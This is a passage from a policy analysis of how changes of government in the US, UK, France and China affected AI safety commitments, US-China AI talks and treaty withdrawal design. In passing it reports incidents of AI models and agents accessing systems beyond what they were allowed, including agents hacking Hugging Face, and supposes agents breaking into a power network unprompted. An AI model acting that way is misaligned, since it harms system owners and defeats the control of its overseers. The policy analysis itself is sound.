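
Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The government's recent budget had provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, though the release does not give AISI's share.

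The change of prime minister may not explain the compact, because Kendall says ministers had already discussed making AI central to the UK's G20 presidency before Burnham took office. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, includes her account and an official's impression that Burnham did not care about AI at all when he arrived. The two governments did act differently in public. Starmer's had declined to sign the Paris statement, while NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reports Burnham's September announcement that he would put AI at the heart of the presidency and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards".

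If that impression is right, Burnham changed his mind in office. He told MPs that the subject had become unthinkably more important in his four months as prime minister. His allies cited the growing number of reports on AI's progress and the people who kept raising it with him, including Carney, President Emmanuel Macron of France and King Charles. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November added urgency. The government was treating the attack as AI-enabled, although investigators had not established who was responsible. Starmer would have faced the same reports and G20 calendar.

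The compact is at an early stage. Burnham and his team worked on the four principles over the weekend before the hearing, according to Enikos, and few people know what form the agreement would take. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards, but his own summit meets that month. Some officials favour starting with technical standards that companies could largely police themselves and leaving any formal agreement on regulation to a second stage, when American or Chinese resistance is likely. Trump will still have almost 14 months in office when the leaders meet, so Britain cannot count on an election to produce a more willing American government in time.

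### Policy that moved while the leaders stayed

The US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal stalled while both leaders who made it were still in office. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, his and Starmer's governments signed the memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. It promised cooperation between the two safety institutes and new research programmes, and the governments announced it alongside £150 billion of planned investment in Britain. American officials suspended work on it that December because they were dissatisfied with British concessions in separate trade talks. In July 2026, shortly before Burnham took office, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* described the deal as reportedly on ice.

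The memorandum's terms tied it to progress on a wider trade agreement, so a dispute over food standards and digital taxes could stop cooperation on AI without anyone objecting to the AI provisions. A new British government willing to offer more on trade might even help revive that cooperation.

British access to new models became less certain under Burnham, but his arrival probably did not cause this. According to Chatham House, the United States had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer, before he took office. The White House also asked the two companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, a request that became public on 24 September, two days after Trump met Burnham in New York.

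On the day of that meeting, Burnham announced a new partnership with the US Department of War on military AI, which The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* had reported in advance. The two governments were extending cooperation between their defence ministries in the same week that the White House was restricting cooperation between testers. A general falling-out between Washington and London would not explain both. The official who explained the request to Politico said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, a reason that was not specific to Britain.

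AISI had little protection against such a request, because its early access rests on voluntary agreements with developers. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to certain American organisations when it announced the model, but said it was working with the US government to widen access to international partners as quickly as possible. If Anthropic wanted to share the model and AISI wanted to test it, the obstacle was the US government, which had made no commitment to either of them.

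When Narayan announced AISI's latest tests in October, the only model he named came from Google, which was not one of the companies in the reported request. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The announcement shows that AISI was still receiving some frontier models, but not that the White House had withdrawn its request or that AISI would receive the next Anthropic model before release.

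Trump's policy at home moved in the other direction. In his first week back in office he had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and he continued to resist new safety rules. On 29 September 2026, 20 months into his term, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should establish:

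- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend, during training and use;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's steps into law. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force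 sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

The accord is domestic, with no foreign government among its signatories. It resembles the voluntary safety commitments that Biden obtained from leading AI companies in 2023. After Trump's election, that approach lapsed for 20 months before the accord revived it. The most likely cause of its return is a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into systems they were not supposed to access.

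France also reversed its emphasis, under the same president. Macron opened the Paris summit in February 2025 by declaring a time for "innovation and acceleration". Six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) signed his government's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

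In the autumn of 2026, leaders in Washington, London and Paris all moved towards safety within about two months. Trump was 20 months into his second term, Burnham had been in office for a few weeks or months, and Macron for more than nine years. Events visible to all three explain this shift better than any election does. The earlier move away from safety is harder to attribute. Trump's return clearly accelerated it, but Macron had already chosen an agenda for the Paris summit that reached well beyond safety before Trump won.

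### Which outcomes turnover explains

The change of government best explains what the United States did in the first half of 2025. Governments that had already been in office for some time made most of the later changes. Several agreements between officials continued under new leaders.

| Commitment | What changed | Outcome | Time elapsed | Does turnover explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American support for the summits' safety agenda | Trump replaced Biden | Refused to sign in Paris | 15 months after Bletchley, 3 weeks after the inauguration | Yes |
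| British support for the same agenda | Labour replaced the Conservatives; Trump replaced Biden | Refused to sign in Paris | 15 months after Bletchley, 7 months after the British election | Not the British election; perhaps the American one |
| Summit declarations | Text dropped frontier risks; same leaders | Both countries signed in New Delhi | 12 months after Paris | Only indirectly, through the text |
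| British safety institute | Labour replaced the Conservatives | Renamed, narrower remit, work on extreme risks continued | 15 months after its launch | Partly |
| American safety institute | Trump replaced Biden | Renamed, new tasks, testing continued | 19 months after its launch | Yes |
| American institute's public reports | Same president | Stopped | By August 2026, 14 months after the renaming | No |
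| Network of institutes | New leaders in the United States, Britain and South Korea | Continued under a new name | About 2 years after the Seoul agreement | It survived turnover |
| UK-Canada partnership | New prime ministers in both countries | Renewed and extended | 29 months | It survived turnover |
| Tech Prosperity Deal | Trade dispute; same leaders | Suspended | 3 months | No |
| British access to new models | American policy on foreign access | Partly interrupted; some access confirmed in October | Weeks | No |
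| Voluntary safety commitments by American companies | Incidents involving AI agents; same president | White House Accord | 20 months after Trump's return | No |
| Manchester Compact | Burnham replaced Starmer, then gave AI more priority | Proposed | 4 months after Burnham took office | Doubtful, since planning began earlier |

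## United States and China: AI talks under two presidents

The United States and China have held official talks on AI under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and Xi Jinping has led China throughout. Comparing the two periods can therefore help show how a change of American president affects an AI commitment. The comparison is imperfect because AI advanced a great deal in between and both governments moved the talks to different ministries.

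### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to open talks on AI at their summit near San Francisco in November 2023, and left the work to diplomats. In April 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in Beijing that the talks would begin within weeks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue ‘in the coming weeks’*. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

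Before the talks, Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, reported that each side would explain how it defined "risk" and "safety" and what it was doing at home, and that American officials expected no joint statement. The two sides issued none. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, attribute the lack of progress partly to who attended, and recommend that each side pair senior officials with real technical experts in future.

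Biden and Xi made more progress themselves when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump's election. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement and notes that an official Chinese summary echoed it.

It is unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed to the Lima statement. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the talks with producing it (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). But Asia Financial reports that the talks were not believed to have covered nuclear decisions, and that Washington had spent months pressing a reluctant Beijing to discuss nuclear arms. The statement may owe more to that effort than to the AI dialogue.

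The Lima statement did not define human control, provide any way to verify it or name officials to follow up on the statement. The leaders addressed other military uses of AI only by stressing the need for prudence.

### How the talks lapsed

Neither government is known to have ended the dialogue. In *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*, Keaten (2024) described the Geneva meeting as the first under an intergovernmental dialogue, which implied that others would follow. No second meeting took place in the remaining eight months of Biden's presidency, and another 16 months passed under Trump before the two governments agreed to talk again.

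The dialogue had therefore stalled before the change of president. The approaching election may explain some of those eight months, since governments often wait for a new counterpart, and Xi told Biden in Lima that China was ready to work with Trump's team. The change of president probably lengthened the gap, because the White House officials who had run the talks left with Biden and Trump spent much of 2025 in a trade war with China.

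Neither government has publicly withdrawn the nuclear statement, and Chinese specialists still treat it as valid. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted by aisafetychina, proposed extending it to Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed rules for assessing risk. But *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published after the September 2026 summit, does not mention the statement.

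When the talks resumed, Beijing largely presented them as new. In 2024 the Foreign Ministry had called Geneva the first meeting of the "inter-governmental dialogue" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Two years later a ministry spokesperson said that Trump and Xi had agreed to "launch" an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. In September 2026 the Commerce Ministry announced a "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultations. This wording let China start again without repudiating Geneva or asking Trump to continue something Biden had begun. That was sensible if, as Janusch argues, Trump feels bound only by deals he negotiated himself.

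### From Beijing to Shenzhen, 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to announce the revival. On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, he told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, chiefly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. The next day, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave a long account of the summit, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), which covers trade, Taiwan, Iran and student exchanges but not AI. His ministry did not confirm the agreement until 19 May, when it issued a statement that Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

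Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took 18 weeks to happen. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York for eight or twelve hours, depending on the account. Most of the agenda was trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence about AI, despite its headline.

Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line", and next wanted to decide which dangers mattered most. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, his examples were uncontrollable agents, non-state actors and cyberattacks by such actors.

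Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, has warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The line is meant to help prevent such mistakes. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company's network on their own. Chinese officials would not know whether the US government had ordered it, and a quick call might persuade them that it had not. But American officials would have to know what the agents had done and be willing to admit it.

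Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the channel in Washington later that week. The two governments described them in almost the same words. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by" November, while the Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue" meeting "in" November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it respected the American choice of term, but the ministry did not adopt it.

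Trump also limited what the dialogue could do. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to a rival he considered at least a year behind (quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Bessent went further, saying in a dinner speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner. In the remarks reported by Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he offered more cooperation on science and technology in general but did not take up the testing idea.

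Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept being fitted into frameworks the United States had defined alone, an objection that could apply to an exchange of test methods. To address it, American officials would have to treat Chinese methods as equally worth learning from, which may be difficult while they also test Chinese models for hidden flaws.

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control and for better coordination against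 its risks, but it does not mention the military.

| Meeting | Leads | Subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | National Security Council and State Department; Chinese Foreign Ministry | Technical risks, definitions, global governance | Exchange of views, no joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Nuclear weapons, military AI | Matching statements on human control of nuclear use |
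| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | AI in general; non-state actors, according to Bessent | Agreement to hold talks |
| New York, September 2026 | Bessent; He Lifeng | Incidents, uncontrollable agents, non-state actors | Formal dialogue, plan for an incident line |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | Risks and benefits of AI | Leaders endorsed the dialogue and incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Military decisions, safety risks | Human involvement in military decisions, in the American account |

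Neither government has presented any of these results as legally binding, so the legal form hardly changed between the two presidents. Shenzhen covers far more than Lima did, since it extends to conventional weapons, but its military part is less well documented. Lima produced matching written statements from both governments, whereas the military part of Shenzhen rests on what one cabinet member said on television. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", because an officer who approves whatever a targeting system recommends is involved in the decision but does not control it.

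### From diplomats to trade negotiators

Security officials and diplomats ran the AI talks under Biden. Under Trump, the Treasury runs them, with trade officials leading on the Chinese side. Bessent brought the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, to the New York meeting. He Lifeng brought Li Chenggang, whom Beijing had just given a higher trade post, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*.

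China's negotiators therefore changed even though its leader and foreign minister did not. In May, the Foreign Ministry was still announcing the dialogue, and Fudan University analysts took its cautious comments before the summit as a sign that diplomats on both sides were preparing the dialogue. By September, the dialogue was part of the eighth round of trade consultations. The most likely reason for the change is that Bessent had taken charge of the subject in Washington, and He Lifeng was already his counterpart.

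The move has advantages. The trade teams meet often, report directly to both presidents and have deadlines, so AI gets regular attention from people who can get a decision. A separate AI dialogue would be easier to forget, as the one in Geneva was.

But trade officials know less about how models fail than a testing institute's staff do, and they do not command armed forces. The two militaries are negotiating their own memorandum on crisis communication, so a mistaken drone attack might be handled through one channel, both or neither. Trade negotiators will also find it hard to keep chips out of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, and Sun told AFP that separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere. A week before Shenzhen, a China Daily (2026) editorial supported the dialogue but accused Washington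 of inconsistency for proposing cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

An unrelated trade dispute could also harm the AI dialogue, as happened with the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal. The US-China trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*.

### Why the talks resumed

Turnover does not explain the revival of the talks well. Trump had been back in office for almost 16 months when he agreed to it, and Xi had been in power for much longer. David Sacks had left as White House AI adviser in March, but no public evidence connects his departure with the decision.

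*Advances in AI.* In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a limited group because of what hackers could do with it. Chow reports that it worried senior officials in both capitals. The two governments agreed to talk a month later, and Bessent's stated worry that non-state actors would obtain such models fits Mythos closely. Chinese interest predated Mythos. In January Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for the official talks to resume, and in February the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. So if Mythos changed either government's position, it was probably the American one. Trump's remarks count against this, since he dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax" and said before the Washington summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

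*Incidents.* Between May and September, Bessent added uncontrollable agents to his list of dangers, and he cited an attack in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Incidents like this may explain why the two sides chose an alert channel as their first project. They are a weaker explanation for why the governments agreed to talk in May, when Bessent was describing a different problem.

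*Trade bargaining.* According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan*, the Beijing summit also produced an order for 200 Boeing aircraft and promises to buy American soybeans and energy, and Washington reportedly cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese buyers shortly afterwards. AI talks could have been a small concession in a larger exchange. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* cites two commentators who link the talks to chip controls. The consultant Paul Triolo thinks a harder line would make technical talks more difficult, and the journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening controls in return for a safety pact.

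On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but in Shenzhen Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. This suggests that access to chips was not China's only reason for joining the talks, although it had only three days to retaliate and may not have wanted to spoil a summit it was hosting.

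*Personal diplomacy.* Every step since 2023 has taken place at a meeting of the two presidents, prepared for one, or carried out what the presidents agreed at one. Wang Yi described the whole relationship as "anchored by presidential engagement". Bessent said his New York talks had turned the leaders' good relations into working-level agreements, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Three summits in seven months gave officials repeated deadlines.

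Yet Trump and Xi had also met in Busan in October 2025, and that meeting did not lead to an AI dialogue because they first had to calm a trade war. By the next summit, the trade truce had lasted about six months and the Mythos model had appeared. Most plausibly, the truce made talks possible, Mythos gave both governments a reason to hold them, and the summits determined their timing. One case is not enough to establish which of these was essential, and a president on worse terms with Xi might not have resumed the talks even with the same truce and the same model.

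### If Trump, Xi or their negotiators left

Before the Shenzhen meeting, the two governments had publicly done little more than promise to create an incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes (2026) noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have settled more in private, but if they did not, a successor would inherit very little.

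If Bessent left the Treasury, his replacement could keep responsibility for AI or pass it to the State Department or the White House. Any of these would bring in new people on the American side, though Greer could provide some continuity. No legal rule makes the Treasury responsible for AI. It seems to have taken on the subject because Bessent wanted it and was already negotiating with China.

A change on the Chinese side is easier to foresee. He Lifeng will be 72 when the Communist Party holds its next congress, due in autumn 2027. By custom he would retire from the party leadership then and from the government the following spring, though Xi has made exceptions for others of that age. Li Chenggang is an obvious person to carry forward knowledge of the talks, since he was in New York and has just been promoted.

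Trump's term ends in January 2029. Wang Yi said in May that the new relationship would guide the two countries for "the next three years and beyond", when Trump had roughly three years left. A successor could drop the dialogue without notice or an announcement, as the experience after Geneva shows. The more likely danger is again that nobody schedules the next meeting. The US midterm elections were a weaker test of durability. The Republicans did badly, but Trump's approach to China did not change, as Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times.

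The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which some people have compared the AI channel, fared better. The two governments set it up in June 1963 in a signed memorandum, with an annex specifying the circuits and equipment. President Kennedy died five months later and Nikita Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, but the hotline stayed in use because technicians on both sides already operated it. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thinks the working-level contacts agreed in Washington are an attempt to make the present stability depend less on the two leaders. The AI channel had no published text like the 1963 memorandum. The military memorandum would be the closest equivalent if the United States and China sign it.

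Xi's departure would be harder to plan for than Trump's, because no date is set for it. Since Xi has personally approved every step, nobody outside Beijing can tell how much other Chinese leaders support the dialogue. Chinese scholars and state media have backed talks fairly consistently since January, which suggests that support extends beyond Xi. However, they also tend to follow the leadership's line.

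Beijing could also stop the AI talks while Xi and Trump are both in office. In August 2022, with no change of leader in either country, China cancelled several military dialogues with the United States and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Wang Yi warned in May, without exempting AI, that mishandling Taiwan would put the entire relationship in "great jeopardy".

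## Designing AI agreements to survive a change of government

Washington or Beijing could pause the AI dialogue for a year without breaking any rule. In many fields the two sides could then resume roughly where they had stopped. Reagan's review of the Law of the Sea draft took most of 1981, but nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially at the time. AI models change much faster, so an agreement on them needs more protection against interruptions.

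### What an interruption could cost

METR, a California research group that tests AI models, measures progress in time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, the best models had time horizons of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. If the trend held, horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months.

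| Length of interruption | Doublings | Growth | What 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 | 2.2-fold | 58 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10-fold | About 7 working weeks |
| 48 months, one US presidential term | 13.3 | About 10,000-fold | About 140 working years |

The bottom row is only arithmetic and is too uncertain to plan around. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But even a 10% error in the doubling time would put growth between 8-fold and 13-fold over 12 months, and between about 4,500-fold and 29,000-fold over four years.

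Multiplying an AI's time horizon by a given factor is not always equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

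METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research is messier and that models do far worse at it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, which suggests a horizon of a few hours at most on that work. The agents still improved quickly, doing better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on tasks half as long in March (23%). The length of task they could complete at a given success rate had therefore roughly doubled, or more, in seven months, whereas it would have nearly quadrupled on METR's trend.

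The trend could also speed up. METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from the models. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

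Time horizons measure how capable models are rather than how dangerous, since a model with a long horizon may have good safeguards and one with a short horizon may still help somebody build a weapon. A working agreement might also slow the trend. The table is therefore a rough guide to how much could change while an agreement was suspended or talks had stopped.

A cap on the computing power used to train models would slow only part of AI progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a cap left unrevised for four years would allow models that would have needed 81 times as much computing at the start. A new government could therefore undermine such an agreement without leaving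 or breaking it, by refusing to revise the cap.

### Two proposals for limiting frontier AI

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a five-year agreement among China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. During the five years, a new organisation would work out conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would then decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

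A party could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months for the case where a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the parties would want to be free to respond by the time the data centre opened. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

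A four-month notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements studied in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010). *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examined 619 environmental agreements and found that about 34% required exactly 12 months' notice and about 2% required more. It also notes that in Koremenos and Nau's data, notice periods tend to be longer where states have more to gain by cheating. A secret training run might bring a very large gain, so by that pattern an AI agreement should have a long notice period.

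Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a much stricter agreement. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The agreement would also stop some research on algorithms, since better algorithms could otherwise make up for the missing chips.

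The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The limits would stay until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest some possible signs, such as a consensus among researchers that their methods for aligning superintelligence work. (They use the word in its older sense, for AI far more intelligent than people, and not in the Trump administration's.)

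A draft treaty published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets out how a state could leave it. Under Article XV, a state that gives notice must spend the next 12 months helping the treaty's agency certify that it will be unable to build dangerous systems after it leaves. The state must hand over its large chip clusters and equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently inoperable. After it has left, the remaining parties may still take "Protective Actions" if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

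| | Finke's proposal | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events that jeopardise the country's supreme interests |
| Notice period | 4 months | 12 months |
| Duties before leaving | None beyond giving notice | Certification, surrender or disabling of chips and chipmaking equipment |
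| Consequences after leaving | Mainly loss of reputation | Possible Protective Actions |

The requirement that a state cite extraordinary events when it withdraws comes from Cold War arms treaties, and it is unlikely to hold back a new government. George W. Bush took office in January 2001 and in December gave notice that the United States would leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He cited the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Russia called the decision a mistake but could not overrule his judgment of what was extraordinary.

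### A hostile government in year two

Suppose each agreement has been in force for 18 months when a member country elects a government that promised to leave it. The new government gives notice on its first day and will be in office for four years.

Under Finke's terms, the government is out of the agreement by month 22. The other parties have four months to change its mind, which is very little time for diplomacy. In 2026 the United States and China took slightly longer, 18 weeks, to hold AI talks they had already agreed to. Meanwhile, the government could build a data centre, because the cap applies to training, not construction. It could begin a training run above the cap on the day it left, and some of its former partners would probably do the same.

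The hostile government might do better by staying in the agreement. Its term lasts until month 66, so it will still be in office in month 60, when the parties decide what happens next. It could remain a member in good standing for three and a half years, then reject the new organisation's conditions and refuse an extension. Companies that expected this would start preparing for larger training runs well before the agreement ended. Finke mentions a variation in which only some of the parties have to approve the next stage. That would remove the hostile government's veto, unless its country was one of those whose approval was required.

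Under Article XV, the same government could not leave until month 30. The extra eight months would give courts and legislators more time to act, and a shaky coalition might fall during them. A departing country that kept to the rules would also forgo nearly a fivefold increase in time horizons over those eight months, at METR's rate.

A government eager to build more powerful AI would gain nothing by leaving the treaty if it first had to give up its chips. The United States would have to hand over or disable the data centres on which its largest companies depend. An American government hostile to the treaty would more likely stay and obstruct it, or break it.

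The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would give the United States and China the two original seats on its Executive Council, which would put either government in a strong position to obstruct the agreement. If the council's decisions needed both members' consent, a single election could bring in a government that blocks them. Scher and colleagues want few parties involved in changing the agreement so that it can adapt quickly, but this only works while those parties want to change it.

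If the government broke the treaty openly, the outcome would depend on how the other parties responded. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions and, if necessary, going on to disrupt the country's AI work. This might stop a small country, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and an attempt to sabotage either one's data centres could start a war.

A long notice period protects the parties from a newly elected government in their own group, but a short one lets them respond sooner to a country outside it. At METR's rate, an outsider's models could improve tenfold in the 12 months that a party had to wait before responding, compared with 2.2-fold in four months. An agreement could require 12 months' notice in general but only four if its inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building the capacity to train above the cap. A new government without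 that confirmation would have to wait the full year. It might accuse the inspectors of overlooking a rival, but it would have to make that case in public.

A minimum period of membership can protect an agreement better than a notice period alone. In *Building Resilient Negotiations with Democracies*, Bell recommends minimum periods that outlast election cycles and a duty to renegotiate in good faith before leaving. Treaties vary widely in how long they bind states. Huikuri (2023) notes that members can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, whereas the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves.

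Under the Paris Agreement's formula of three years' membership followed by a year's notice, the hostile government could not leave until month 48. It would then be outside the agreement for the last 18 months of its term, compared with 44 months under Finke's terms and 36 under Article XV. But unless the three-year minimum restarted after each review, a government that came to power in year four could give notice immediately.

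The naval powers accepted a much longer commitment in 1922. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their warships, no party could leave before the end of 1936, and a party leaving then had to give two years' notice. The treaty lasted through several changes of government in Washington, London and Tokyo. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone two years later. Finke points out that some parties had broken its spirit or its terms before then. But warships take years to build, and few governments would commit today to one AI policy for 14 years.

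The agreement should also specify what happens when a government cancels its notice of withdrawal. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the decision one day before it was due to take effect. In 2003, under a different leader, it claimed that it had only that one day of the notice period left to serve. Many other parties never recognised the withdrawal. A clause requiring a full notice period after each new notice would have ruled out North Korea's claim.

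### Supports beyond the exit clause

A domestic law that repeats the agreement's limits is probably the strongest protection against a new leader. A leader who left the agreement would still be bound by the law, as South Africa's government would have been if it had left the International Criminal Court. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his own authority, but repealing a statute would normally have required 60 votes in the Senate.

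A hostile government can decline to enforce a law or cut the budget of the agency responsible, and it may have enough seats to repeal the law. The larger difficulty is passing the law in the first place. Labour has yet to pass the one it promised for Britain's safety institute.

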